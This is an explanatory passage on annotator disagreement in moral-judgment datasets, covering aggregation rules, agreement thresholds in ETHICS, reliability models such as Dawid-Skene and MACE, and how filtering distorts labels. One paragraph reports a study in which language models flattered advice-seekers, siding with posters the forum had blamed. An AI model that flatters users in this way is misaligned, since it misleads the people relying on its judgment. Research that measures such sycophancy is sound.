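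The second controversial pair, which split about 53 to 47, is the closest match to the wedding item. If everyone had answered at random, each person's answers would have matched their own more frequent choice about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 86%, so most participants had a real preference. We can estimate from the average and spread of these scores that a person asked twice about this pair would give two different answers about a fifth of the time, while two different people would disagree about half the time. So wavering accounts for a good part of the split, and lasting differences between people account for more.

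The wavering doesn't seem to come from carelessness. On that same pair, participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice, and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They also had to confirm every choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Closer decisions predicted more wavering. The team used each participant's answers to estimate how much weight they gave each feature, then added up the weights to score each patient. On the controversial pairs, the gap between the two patients' scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the stability of the answers.

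A participant who gives different answers to a close decision in different sessions may have changed their mind, or may have thought throughout that the two patients had equal claims and picked one because the form required it. In the second case, the person's view is stable even though their answers vary. The coin-flip option that McElfresh and colleagues tested would at least partly separate these two groups.

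The team trained small statistical models on participants' answers and used them to predict each participant's answer to every possible pair. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. This gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because each same-person model was trained on only one session, while the models of different people used all their sessions. Even when the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without lapses, the models from different sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time. The repeated pairs, which don't depend on a model, show a much larger difference between disagreeing with oneself and disagreeing with others.

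The participants had no stake in the outcome and were mostly in the United States, and 30 of the 82 recruits gave too few answers to include. The rates may differ for doctors, or for quarrels about weddings. But if the rates are similar for moral datasets, a noticeable share of people who cast a single vote on a contested item would vote the other way a week later.

### The case for removing disagreement

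Many builders treat disagreement as noise. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022) make one of the clearest arguments for doing so in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*. Their annotators labeled which moral concerns a text expresses, using the categories of moral foundations theory (care or harm, fairness or cheating, loyalty or betrayal, authority or subversion, purity or degradation). The task involved moral language, but the annotators did not judge whether anybody had acted wrongly.

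The team measured disagreement about a text by the *entropy* of its labels:

entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of all the labels given to the text that fall in one category, and the sum runs over the categories. Entropy is zero when every label is the same and highest when the labels are evenly spread. With logarithms to base 2, a five-to-zero vote on the jar has an entropy of 0, and a three-to-two vote on the wedding has 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for two answers. One tweet in the data, about the death of Freddie Gray after an arrest by Baltimore police, received two votes each for harm, cheating, betrayal and "non-moral", and one each for authority and subversion. Its entropy is 2.52.

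The researchers removed the texts with the highest entropy, split the rest 70/30 into training and test sets, and trained a language model to predict each text's majority label. For comparison, they removed the same share of texts at random. On a collection of tweets, removing high-entropy texts made the model more accurate, while removing texts at random did not. The gain was small on Reddit comments, and there was none on news articles, where many passages had only one annotator and therefore an entropy of zero, however doubtful the label.

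The gain on tweets is partly circular because the team filtered the data before splitting it into training and test sets, which removed hard items from the test as well. Suppose a test has 80 items like the jar, on which a model matches the majority 95% of the time, and 20 like the wedding, on which it does so 55% of the time. The model scores 87% overall. If the builder deletes the 20 contested items, the same model scores 95%. Random removal doesn't correct for this, because it leaves the proportion of hard items unchanged. A fairer experiment would filter only the training data and use the same test set for every model.

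Even that experiment would use the majority label as its target, so a model that improved on it would have become better at predicting majorities, whether the dissenters had been careless or had disagreed on principle. Mokhberian and colleagues give an example of disagreement on principle, in which annotators labeled a tweet welcoming the arrest of six police officers differently depending on whether they supported the police. They acknowledge that a filter might remove texts from particular groups of people, and suggest filtering each group separately to keep a balance.

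High entropy doesn't always mean disagreement in these data either, because annotators could give a tweet several labels. If all of them chose both harm and cheating, they would agree completely, yet the entropy would be 1. The Freddie Gray tweet is at least partly such a case, since the researchers describe it as really containing several moral concerns.

The team's other method removes individual labels instead of whole texts. It uses a language model to place texts with similar meanings near each other, and drops a label when it doesn't fit the labels of nearby texts. This improved the results on all three collections. It is better suited to catching slips, but if an annotator always reads a certain kind of text differently from everyone else, those labels will also look like errors.

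A reasonable argument for filtering still holds without these experiments. If a vote is nearly even, the majority label is nearly accidental, so a model shouldn't be trained to be certain of it. Someone who needs only a model of clear-cut cases loses little by leaving such items out. But although a single label is a bad summary of a split vote, that isn't evidence that the votes were mistaken.

### The case for keeping it

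Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, named the opposing view, defining human label variation as plausible variation in annotation. It can arise because an item is ambiguous, an annotator is uncertain, people truly disagree, or several answers are correct. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement", which suggests that the views can't all hold. She treats errors, such as slips of attention, as a separate category and assumes that annotators usually give their best judgment.

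She objects to majority labels because they discard information about how people see an item, which affects training and evaluation as well as the data. She also objects to filtering out low-agreement items, because it wastes data and models trained only on high-agreement items can perform worse, as earlier researchers had found. She urges dataset builders to publish every annotator's labels, along with the time taken and anything else they know about how the labels were produced.

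Plank's examples come mostly from general language tasks, such as deciding which sense of a word a writer intended. Two readings of an ambiguous sentence can both be correct, but it is less obvious that "wrong" and "not wrong" can both be correct about the same wedding. A builder whose labels are descriptive can accept Plank's proposal without settling that question. Calling both answers "plausible" is a stronger claim, and somebody has to decide which answers qualify. Plank acknowledges that separating errors from real variation is an unsolved problem that few researchers have worked on.

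### Having annotators review their own reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate error from genuine variation in natural language inference, a task without moral content. Four annotators labeled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four saw all the labels and reasons for every item, with names removed, and decided whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if the people who had given it rejected all their own reasons for it.

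In one example, annotators cast four votes for three different answers, two of which turned out to be errors. The premise stated that a newspaper's price for printed inserts "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the annotators had to decide whether it followed that inserts can cost as much as $5. Two answered that the text left this open because it gave only the lowest price. One answered that it followed, with the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", but later rejected this, as did everybody else. Another answered that the text contradicted the $5 price and also took this back, although two other annotators found the reason acceptable.

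Across the dataset, annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 reasons. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the team removed the reasons that annotators had withdrawn. It rose to 0.69 when the team kept only reasons that most of the other annotators accepted, though part of that rise is automatic because the rule removes unpopular answers. Even then, items had 1.28 acceptable labels on average. Both errors and real variation were therefore common, but the researchers had chosen these items because earlier annotators disagreed about them.

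Filtering by votes assumes that unpopular answers tend to be mistakes, which the same data can test. All 500 items came from an older dataset in which 100 crowdworkers had labeled each one. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked their own annotators' labels by how few of those crowdworkers had chosen them. The annotators later judged only 35 of the 100 least popular labels to be errors. That is more than twice the error rate for labels in general, but the annotators still considered most of these unpopular labels valid.

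The method's definition of error has a weakness. Annotators may reject their own earlier reasons because they have seen a better argument and changed their minds, or because they are torn and their judgment varies from day to day. In either case, their first answer may not have been a mistake. Annotators can also reread a bad reason and approve it again, so the method can miss real errors.

For the wedding item, this kind of review would probably remove "wrong, because he went to a party instead" and keep both "wrong, because a wedding only happens once" and "not wrong, because he needed the job". It would also flag reasons that depend on invented facts. People may not withdraw moral verdicts as readily as they withdrew the $5 answer, since a moral reason is harder to refute by pointing to the text.

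In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) used a second review for a task closer to ethics. Their annotators decided whether German texts use moral values to support a demand, as in an appeal to stop eating meat because it makes animals suffer. They did not judge whether the demand was right. Two annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.71. Yet when three experts reviewed the test passages labeled "no", they found 278 that should have been labeled "yes". Agreement therefore does not rule out error, because two annotators can overlook the same thing.

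### Looking for stable patterns in each annotator

The VariErr data have become a testing ground for a further question, which is whether the remaining differences belong to the items or to the people. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the answer that annotator i believes to be correct for item j as

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here μⱼ is the interpretation that annotators share, and δᵢⱼ is the stable difference between that interpretation and annotator i's own. The label the annotator gives also depends on how difficult the item is, on general habits (such as being strict) and on momentary lapses. If δᵢⱼ is always zero, there is a single truth that people report with more or less error, which is the assumption behind most models of annotator reliability.

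Chew and colleagues looked at who had accepted whose reasons in the second round. Acceptance varied slightly more between reviewers (a variance of 1.16 on the model's scale) than between items (0.94). If disagreement came only from hard items, it would have varied between items but hardly at all between reviewers. Certain pairs of annotators were also more likely to accept each other's reasons than their general strictness would predict (a variance of 0.23). They conclude that the data fit individual truths better than a single shared one.

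The numbers seem to support a more mixed conclusion. Differences between annotators may mean only that some are harder to please. The pairing effect is better evidence of different interpretations, but it is the smallest of the three effects. With only four annotators, every estimate except the one for items is shaky.

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a program to tell which of the four annotators had written a given label and reason, after removing as much of the item's own content as possible. The program was right 57.3% of the time from one answer, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 answers by the same person. A builder with one vote per person would therefore be unlikely to see a stable pattern, even where a strong one exists. Such patterns also make it possible to train models that predict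 individual annotators.

The program recognized annotators partly by their style, so being recognizable doesn't by itself show that an annotator has a distinct point of view. One annotator wrote longer reasons than the rest, and another used more words like "might" and wrote more often in the first person. The annotators also differed in their labels, with one choosing "neutral" more often than the others.

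A stable pattern can also come from a consistent mistake. Chew and colleagues warn that two annotators may agree regularly because they share a shortcut or the same training, and that a lasting split may simply separate experts from novices. In moral judgment, prejudice can also produce a stable pattern. An annotator who excuses men for missing a wedding but blames women for it would pass every attention check, give the same answers two weeks later and stand by their reasons.

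## Majority votes and agreement thresholds

A dataset builder with one vote per person usually can't tell why a panel split, and most datasets need a single answer for each item, so the builder picks an aggregation rule. Nearly any rule gives the same result on the jar item. On the wedding item, the rule helps determine whether the scenario is labeled "wrong", labeled "not wrong" or dropped from the dataset.

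### From votes to one answer

Under *majority vote*, the label is the answer that more than half of the panel gave. When annotators have more than two options, there may be no such answer, in which case builders usually take the most common one. *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it* (Basile, 2020) describes this *relative majority*, or plurality, as the most straightforward way to compile a gold standard. A *supermajority* rule requires a larger share, such as two-thirds or four-fifths, and *unanimity* requires all annotators to agree.

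The relative majority can depend on how a dataset's builder groups the answers. Suppose eight forum members judge a post, and three blame the author, two blame the other person, two blame nobody and one asks for more information. The relative majority blames the author. Many researchers reduce these verdicts to two, counting "nobody" in the author's favor and ignoring requests for information. The same votes then clear the author by four to three.

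Rules also differ in what happens when no answer gets enough votes. Dietrich and List's *Judgement aggregation by quota rules* (2007) studies rules under which a group accepts a claim if enough members accept it, and otherwise does not. If a builder set a quota of four in five for "wrong" and stored everything else as "not wrong", a three-to-two vote against the narrator would produce the label "not wrong". Builders of moral datasets more often use an *agreement threshold*, which sets the same minimum share of votes for either answer and removes any item where neither answer reaches it.

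The builder also needs a rule for ties. If the wedding item had only two possible answers, a panel of eight, the median number of verdicts per post in Scruples, would split four to four on it 26% of the time. The builder can toss a coin, use a default answer, drop the item or ask one more person. Some teams also try to resolve disagreements through what Basile calls *harmonization*, in which the annotators discuss the item, reread the guidelines or call in another judge. This works well for careless mistakes but is riskier for moral judgments because, as Chen and colleagues found, people who learn that they are in the minority often lose confidence or switch sides even when they hear no arguments.

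### The thresholds in ETHICS

Hendrycks and colleagues used four different rules in building ETHICS:

| Part of ETHICS | Who judged | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality (short scenarios), justice, duty | 5 workers | At least 4 agree |
| Virtue (does this trait fit this person?) | 3 workers | All 3 agree |
| Utilitarianism (which of two scenarios is more pleasant?) | 7 workers | A majority agrees |
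| Everyday morality (long forum posts) | Forum voters | At least 95% of votes agree |

The writer of each short scenario already had an answer in mind, so a rule like "four of five agree" can mean two things. The builder can keep any scenario on which four workers agree with each other and store their answer, or, more strictly, can also require that answer to match the writer's. For the utilitarian pairs, seven people choosing between two scenarios always produce a majority, so a majority rule removes nothing unless that majority has to match the writer's ranking.

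### Counting verdicts or taking the top comment

A builder who uses forum posts can count the members' verdicts or use the upvotes on them. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) describes how r/AmItheAsshole reaches a decision. An upvote adds a point to a comment and a downvote subtracts one. After 18 hours, a bot tags the post with the verdict from the highest-scoring comment, and this tag is called the *flair*.

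Suppose eight members comment on the wedding. Three blame the narrator, and their comments score 500, 10 and 10. The other five don't, and their comments score 120 each. The top comment determines the flair, so the narrator gets the blame. The narrator would be cleared by five to three if we counted comments, as Lourie and colleagues did for Scruples, and by 600 to 520 if we added up the scores. Under the top-comment rule, members who share a view can lose by spreading their upvotes over several comments. A comment may also win because it came early or was funny.

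The flair is easy to collect, and researchers still use it. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) takes the top comment as the community's judgment. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) also takes its labels from the flair, but reports the winning verdict's share of the votes as well. *SocialGaze* (2024) describes the official verdict as the one whose comments have the largest share of upvotes, which would be a different rule from the one Nguyen and colleagues describe. *SocialGaze* keeps only posts on which more than 70% of judgments agree, and calls the result a "human consensus" rather than ground truth.

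The choice matters most when a model's disagreement with the label counts as a fault. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models flatter people who ask for advice. It used the top comment as the ground truth for 4,000 posts, half of which had a top comment blaming the poster. On average, the models sided with the poster in 42% of the cases where the top comment blamed them. Some of that is surely flattery, as when a model praised someone for leaving trash bags on a tree branch in a park. But the top comment doesn't show how many forum members disagreed with it. If some of the posts were like the wedding case, a model could side with the poster for the same reasons as nearly half of the forum.

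### How often another panel would reverse the label

The votes of a panel are a sample, so the builder can calculate how often a different panel would have produced a different label. Suppose each annotator is drawn at random and answers alone, and a share p of the population would answer "wrong". The probability that exactly k of n annotators answer "wrong" is

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. For the wedding, p is 0.55. Exactly three of five annotators answer "wrong" with probability 10 × 0.55³ × 0.45², or 0.337. Exactly four do so with probability 0.206, and all five with probability 0.050. Together these make 0.593, so a panel of five labels the wedding "wrong" 59% of the time and "not wrong" 41% of the time.

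Two independent panels give opposite labels with probability 2 × 0.593 × 0.407, or 48%, since either panel could be the one that says "wrong". If coin tosses decided the labels, the probability would be 50%. For the jar, where p is 0.95, a panel of five gets a majority for "not wrong" about once in 860 tries, and two panels give opposite labels 0.2% of the time.

Larger panels help with the wedding, but slowly:

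| Annotators per panel | Majority says "wrong" | Two panels give opposite labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 49% |
| 5 | 59% | 48% |
| 11 | 63% | 46% |
| 25 | 69% | 42% |
| 51 | 76% | 36% |
| 101 | 84% | 26% |

A panel would need about 270 annotators for a 95% chance that its majority matches the population's. The Condorcet jury theorem, an argument that large groups find the truth, relies on the same arithmetic, but here a larger panel is only more likely to reflect what most people think.

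Real annotators are not random draws, and those recruited from a site that attracts one kind of person will give stable majorities that annotators from another site would overturn. Still, relabeling changes some labels in practice. In the task with captions and photographs, Riedler and colleagues compared an older dataset's labels with the majority votes of five new annotators who saw the photographs. The new majorities matched 83% of the "contradicts" labels, 71% of the "neither" labels and 69% of the "follows" labels. That task has three answers and no moral content, so the figures show only that a stored label can change on relabeling even when the question is about what a picture contains.

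Small panels judging moral questions often decide by one vote. Shafiei and colleagues settled disagreements among three annotators by majority vote. Before reading the consequences, pairs of annotators agreed on what to do in about 66% of the 100 dilemmas. All three pairs agree when a vote is unanimous, but only one pair agrees when it is two to one, so an average of 66% means that about half of the labels were decided by two-to-one votes.

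Two recent papers found that smaller panels can be enough, but for purposes other than labeling single items, so neither result conflicts with the table. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a language model can replace human annotators, and got stable results with panels of 3, 5, 7 and 10 on six datasets with low agreement, including Scruples. The test evaluates a model once, over a hundred or more items, so chance variation in single labels can average out. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that extra annotators add little after about 20 per item when estimating how polarized the votes on an item are. Twenty people are enough to show that the wedding divides opinion, but not to show reliably which side is larger.

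Averaging also fails when two models have nearly equal scores. *STABLEVAL* (2026) proves that if even one label depends on a single vote, randomly dropping annotators can't be expected to leave a ranking of AI systems intact. The proof doesn't show that the effect is large. But a panel of five splits three to two on the wedding 61% of the time, so a test with many such items would have many labels that one person could reverse by changing their vote.

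### What gets through a filter

Agreement thresholds are meant to solve this problem by removing close votes. On the wedding item, at least four of five annotators answer "wrong" 25.6% of the time, and at least four answer "not wrong" 13.1% of the time. So 39% of items that divide people 55 to 45 would pass the filter in ETHICS, and a third of those would be labeled with the minority's answer. Nothing in the stored labels would distinguish these items from the jar, which passes 98% of the time.

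If the four annotators also have to match the writer, fewer contested items pass. An item whose writer intended the wedding as wrongdoing passes 26% of the time, always with the majority's answer, while one whose writer intended it as acceptable passes 13% of the time, always with the minority's. If writers hold the two views in the same proportions as everyone else, 20% of such items pass, and 30% of those carry the minority's answer. Requiring a match with the writer therefore works well for keeping contested items out, but only slightly improves the accuracy of the labels on those that pass.

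The other rules in ETHICS behave quite differently on the same two items. The last row assumes exactly 100 independent voters, which forum members are not:

| Rule | Jar kept | Wedding kept | Kept weddings with the minority's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 of 5 | 98% | 39% | 34% |
| All 3 of 3 | 86% | 26% | 35% |
| Majority of 7, no match with the writer required | 100% | 100% | 39% |
| At least 95 of 100 | 62% | practically none | practically none |

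Requiring three annotators to agree unanimously discards about one in seven items on which 95% of people would agree, and still keeps a quarter of the items on which people are evenly split. A majority vote of seven annotators is the loosest rule, and this may have weakened the utilitarian labels in ETHICS, which were produced that way. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) disagreed with 19% of these labels in a sample of 100 pairs.

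Larger panels improve a filter much faster than they improve a majority vote. If the builder keeps the threshold at 80% and adds annotators, the wedding soon stops getting through:

| Annotators needed to agree | Jar kept | Wedding kept | Kept weddings with the minority's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 98% | 39% | 34% |
| 8 of 10 | 99% | 13% | 22% |
| 16 of 20 | Over 99% | 2% | 8% |

Twenty votes per item can separate clear cases from even splits quite well. Cases between the two remain a problem at any panel size. If exactly 80% of people would call an act wrong, a filter that requires four in five votes to agree removes it 26% of the time with a panel of five, and there is no obvious reason to call the act either clear or contested.

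### What filtering does to a dataset

If half the items in a pool of 100 are like the jar and half are like the wedding, the four-of-five rule keeps, on average, 49 jar items and 19 wedding items. Two random annotators would agree on an item in the original pool 70.5% of the time. They agree on the remaining items 84.7% of the time in the votes that the builder used for filtering.

Only part of that improvement is real. If new annotators judged the 68 remaining items, they would agree 79.1% of the time, because the filter kept some weddings whose panels leaned heavily one way by chance. Measuring agreement after filtering with the same votes therefore overstates how clear the items are. An accurate figure requires new annotators, like the ten in India who relabeled the ETHICS test set. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had three new people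 judge each of 500 selected ETHICS items and found 88.1% agreement.

In the same example, about 7 of the 68 remaining labels carry the minority's answer because of who happened to be on those panels. A model that always gave the answer most people would give would therefore score only about 90% on average. ETHICS' writers were aiming for clear cases, so their pool presumably contained fewer scenarios as divisive as the wedding, and the loss in score would be smaller. But a builder who has thrown away the votes can't estimate that loss.

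Filters can also be much stricter than the one in ETHICS. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), which tests groups of language models that debate each other, uses 100 Scruples items with more than 45 participants each and an entropy limit of 0.05. If that limit applies to the ordinary entropy of the votes, less than 1% of the participants can have dissented on any item. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) filters even the ambiguous dilemmas in the MoralChoice dataset, keeping only those for which three annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions breaks the relevant moral rule.

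A filtered dataset may also have imbalanced labels. In the dataset SocialGaze uses, 84.1% of the labels are "not at fault" for the post's author, so a model that always gave that answer would score 84.1%. Balancing the labels fixes this but doesn't restore the contested items that filtering removed.

### The defense of clear cases

Clear cases are useful for testing models because a mismatch between the model's answer and the label is easier to interpret. A model that labels robbing a charity jar as acceptable has almost certainly failed at something basic. But a mismatch on a contested question, such as what siblings owe each other, may mean only that the panel split three to two.

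Clear cases seem to be a good way to detect failure, but passing them is a weaker reason to trust a model. People seldom ask for advice about cases as clear as stealing from a charity jar. They presumably depend on advice most in the gray area where people disagree, a point *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) makes.

Russo and colleagues collected 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole with 51,776 judgments, and asked each model about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. They then compared the share of "acceptable" answers from people with the share from each model. The shares were close when at least 90% of people agreed. When people split almost evenly, the shares differed by about 0.34 on average for the GPT models and 0.30 for a panel of different models.

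Part of that increase is automatic, because a model that always gives the majority's answer will be off by 0.05 on an item that divides people 95 to 5 and by 0.45 on one that divides them 55 to 45. The result shows that the models, which date from 2025 or earlier, often gave one verdict, usually "acceptable", where people gave two. Because part of the increase is automatic, it doesn't show that the models reasoned worse about hard cases. A test limited to clear cases can't detect this reliance on one verdict, since it rewards giving a single verdict on every item.

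The defense also assumes that the filter selects clear cases, but a panel of five annotators can do this only roughly. An item that is clear to one panel can be contested elsewhere, for instance if all the annotators come from countries where a job interview is considered a good excuse. A builder who wants a test of basic competence can meet most of these objections by using larger panels, publishing the votes and reporting how many items the filter removed. The score then clearly measures how often the model agrees with people on questions where those people hardly disagree.

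### Majorities that contradict each other

Majority vote can produce labels that can't all be true, even if every annotator is careful and consistent. This problem is called the *discursive dilemma*. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces it to work on courts by Kornhauser and Sager (1986) and credits List and Pettit (2002) with the first mathematical treatment. In the standard example, three judges decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is liable, which requires both. A majority can answer yes to each of the first two questions and no to the last.

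The same thing can happen with the wedding. Suppose three annotators accept that the narrator did wrong if, and only if, the narrator owed it to the brother to attend and the interview was not a good enough excuse:

| | Owed it to the brother to attend | Interview was not a good enough excuse | Did wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
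| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every row except the last is consistent. If the builder stores the three majorities as gold labels, the dataset will record that the narrator had a duty, had no adequate excuse and did nothing wrong. A model that answers these items consistently will lose at least one point.

A high enough threshold prevents this contradiction. Suppose five people judge all three claims and the builder keeps a label only if at least four of them agree. At most one person dissents from each label, so at most three people dissent at all, and at least two accept all three labels. A consistent person can't accept contradictory labels, so the three labels can't contradict each other. Dietrich and List worked out which thresholds are sufficient in general. The more claims a contradiction involves, the higher the threshold has to be. With five claims that can't all be true, each of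 five annotators could reject a different one, and all five claims would pass with four votes.

This protection also requires the same people to judge all the connected claims. Basile notes that crowdsourcing platforms divide items among workers unpredictably. If different panels judge the duty, the excuse and the verdict, the resulting labels can contradict each other even when four-fifths of each panel supports its label.

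A builder can avoid the contradiction by asking for fewer labels, but the verdict then depends on which labels they choose. If they take majorities only on the duty and the excuse and derive the verdict from those, it is "wrong". The same three annotators' opinions give "not wrong" if they take a majority only on the verdict.

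## Estimating a hidden true label from annotators' reliability

Majority vote gives every annotator the same weight, including one who clicks without reading. A builder could give accurate annotators more weight, but has no correct answers to identify them with. A *reliability model* estimates the true labels and each annotator's accuracy together. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) developed the standard version for patient records, which contain errors of observation even where nobody can look up the true answer.

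### The Dawid and Skene model

The model assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes. It describes each annotator by a *confusion matrix*, a table with the probability of each answer for each possible true label. A strict annotator might have this one:

| True label | Answers "wrong" | Answers "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 95% | 5% |
| Not wrong | 30% | 70% |

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explicitly states two further assumptions, that each annotator behaves the same way throughout and that annotators make errors independently. The second is doubtful for moral judgments, because forum members read each other's verdicts and people who share a moral outlook disagree with the majority on the same items.

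A computer fits the model by alternating between two steps, usually starting from the vote shares. In the first step, it estimates the labels from the current confusion matrices:

P(zᵢ = k) ∝ πₖ × Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the hidden label of item i, yᵢⱼ is annotator j's answer, πₖ is the share of items whose true label is k, and θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that annotator j answers l when the true label is k. Π means the product over all annotators who judged the item, and ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

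In the second step, the computer re-estimates the shares and the confusion matrices from those label probabilities:

πₖ = (1/N) × Σᵢ P(zᵢ = k)

θⱼ(k, l) = [Σ P(zᵢ = k) over the items that j answered with l] / [Σ P(zᵢ = k) over all items that j answered]

The *expectation-maximization* (EM) algorithm repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure", but *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) cautions that it is hard to establish in general how good the algorithm's solution is.

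Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo judge the same 20 scenarios. They all agree on 12. Cleo is alone against the other two on 5, Ana on 2 and Ben on 1. To keep the arithmetic short, give each annotator a single accuracy for both labels and assume that the labels are equally common. Measured against the majority, Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 95% and Cleo 75%. On the scenario where Ben stands alone, the odds in favor of Ana and Cleo's answer are then (0.90/0.10) × (0.75/0.25) / (0.95/0.05), or 1.42 to 1, which is a probability of 59%. That is less than certain, so the next round gives Ben partial credit for his answer and takes some away from the other two:

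| Round | Ana's accuracy | Ben's accuracy | Cleo's accuracy | Probability that Ana and Cleo are right against Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 75% | 59% |
| 2 | 89% | 95% | 72% | 51% |
| 3 | 88% | 96% | 71% | 47% |
| Final | 86% | 98% | 71% | 21% |

Ben's answer becomes the label, although two of the three annotators rejected it. The only evidence for it is that Ben agreed with the others more often on other scenarios. This is the result the builder wants if Ana and Cleo overlooked a detail in the scenario. But in the wedding scenario, it is hard to see why agreeing with people about theft and lateness should make Ben an authority on what siblings owe each other.

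### What the model's probability means

Suppose ten annotators judge the wedding, and seven answer "wrong" and three "not wrong". Each has an accuracy of 0.8, and both labels are equally likely before the vote. Every "wrong" vote multiplies the odds of "wrong" by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and every "not wrong" vote divides them by 4. The three "not wrong" votes cancel three of the "wrong" votes, leaving four, so the odds of "wrong" are 4⁴, or 256 to 1, and its probability is 256/257, or 99.6%.

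The 99.6% is the probability that the true label is "wrong", assuming that a true label exists and that each of the ten annotators detects it independently with 80% accuracy. It doesn't estimate the share of people who hold that view, which was seven in ten on this panel. Only the difference between the two vote counts affects the probability, so a large panel can bring it close to certainty even when opinion is almost evenly divided. If 100 such annotators split 55 to 45, the odds in favor of the majority label are over a million to one.

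Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found the same effect in two collections of real ratings, in which many people had rated the same chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe. Kohli ran the Dawid and Skene model on samples of 3 to 20 ratings per conversation. It assigned a probability above 99% to one answer for 92% of the conversations in one collection and 98% in the other. According to the fitted confusion matrices, raters recognized unsafe conversations 78% to 83% of the time but safe ones only 50% to 61% of the time, little better than chance. The model had accounted for the disagreement by treating the raters as poor judges of safe conversations.

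Kohli compared the results with the vote shares among all the raters, and a plain count of the sampled votes came much closer to those shares than the model did. Kohli acknowledges that this is an unfair test of the model if a true label exists, because the model is designed to find that label and discard the rest.

Part of the overconfidence comes from leaving out how difficult each item is, an omission that *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out. An extension called GLAD adds it. In the form given by *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the probability that annotator j labels item i correctly is

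1 / (1 + exp(−αⱼβᵢ))

where αⱼ is the annotator's ability and βᵢ is how easy the item is. When βᵢ is close to 0, even an able annotator is right only about half the time, so the votes carry little weight and the label stays uncertain. That would be a more honest result for the wedding, but GLAD still describes the item as a hard question with a hidden answer.

### MACE and annotators who aren't trying

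Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, had a particular problem in mind, which was paid workers who click quickly to earn more. In their model, an annotator does one of two things with each item. With probability θⱼ, called *competence*, the annotator gives the true label. Otherwise the annotator ignores the item and answers from habit, choosing answer l with probability ξⱼ(l). The probability that annotator j answers l is therefore

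- θⱼ + (1 − θⱼ) × ξⱼ(l) if l is the true label
- (1 − θⱼ) × ξⱼ(l) if it isn't

A worker with a competence of 0.6 who clicks "not wrong" whenever they aren't reading will answer "wrong" to 60% of the items whose true label is "wrong" and to none of the others. Under MACE, a "wrong" vote from this worker means the true label must be "wrong", while a "not wrong" vote is weak evidence, only 2.5 times as likely if the act is acceptable as if it is wrong. Dawid and Skene's confusion matrix can describe both this worker and a careful annotator with a bias. MACE can't describe the careful annotator, because it assumes that anyone who tries gets the answer right. Hovy and colleagues admit that this assumption is unrealistic and accept it to keep the model simple. When the labels are moral judgments, MACE therefore has to count a thoughtful dissenter as someone who wasn't trying.

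MACE matched or slightly beat majority vote on three language tasks with expert answer keys. It agreed with the experts on 93% of items in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 90% for majority vote, and on 94% in a task about the order of events, compared with 93%. In the third task, nearly everybody was right and both methods reached 99%. MACE's estimates of workers' competence correlated at about 0.9 with their actual accuracy. Lourie and colleagues later used MACE to vet workers for Scruples.

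### How a consistent minority loses its vote

In the Dawid and Skene model, a vote from an annotator with an estimated accuracy below 0.5 counts as evidence against the answer they gave. Suppose five annotators judge the wedding. Four have an accuracy of 0.8 and split two to two, so their votes cancel. The fifth has an estimated accuracy of 0.3 and answers "wrong", making a majority of three to two for "wrong". But the fifth vote multiplies the odds of "wrong" by 0.3/0.7, which lowers its probability to 30%, so the item gets the label "not wrong".

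Reversing an annotator's votes is sensible if the annotator has mixed up the two buttons. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a labeling task with known correct labels and twelve annotators, two of whom were wrong more often than right. With five annotators per item, majority vote recovered 87.3% of the labels and the Dawid and Skene model recovered 94.4%. Without those two annotators, the model's lead shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

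Now suppose the fifth annotator believes family nearly always comes before work. The dataset consists of conflicts between family and work, and most other annotators usually excuse the person who chose work. Even after reading every scenario carefully, the fifth annotator could easily match the estimated labels only 30% of the time. The more predictably someone opposes the consensus, the more strongly their votes count as evidence for the opposite label.

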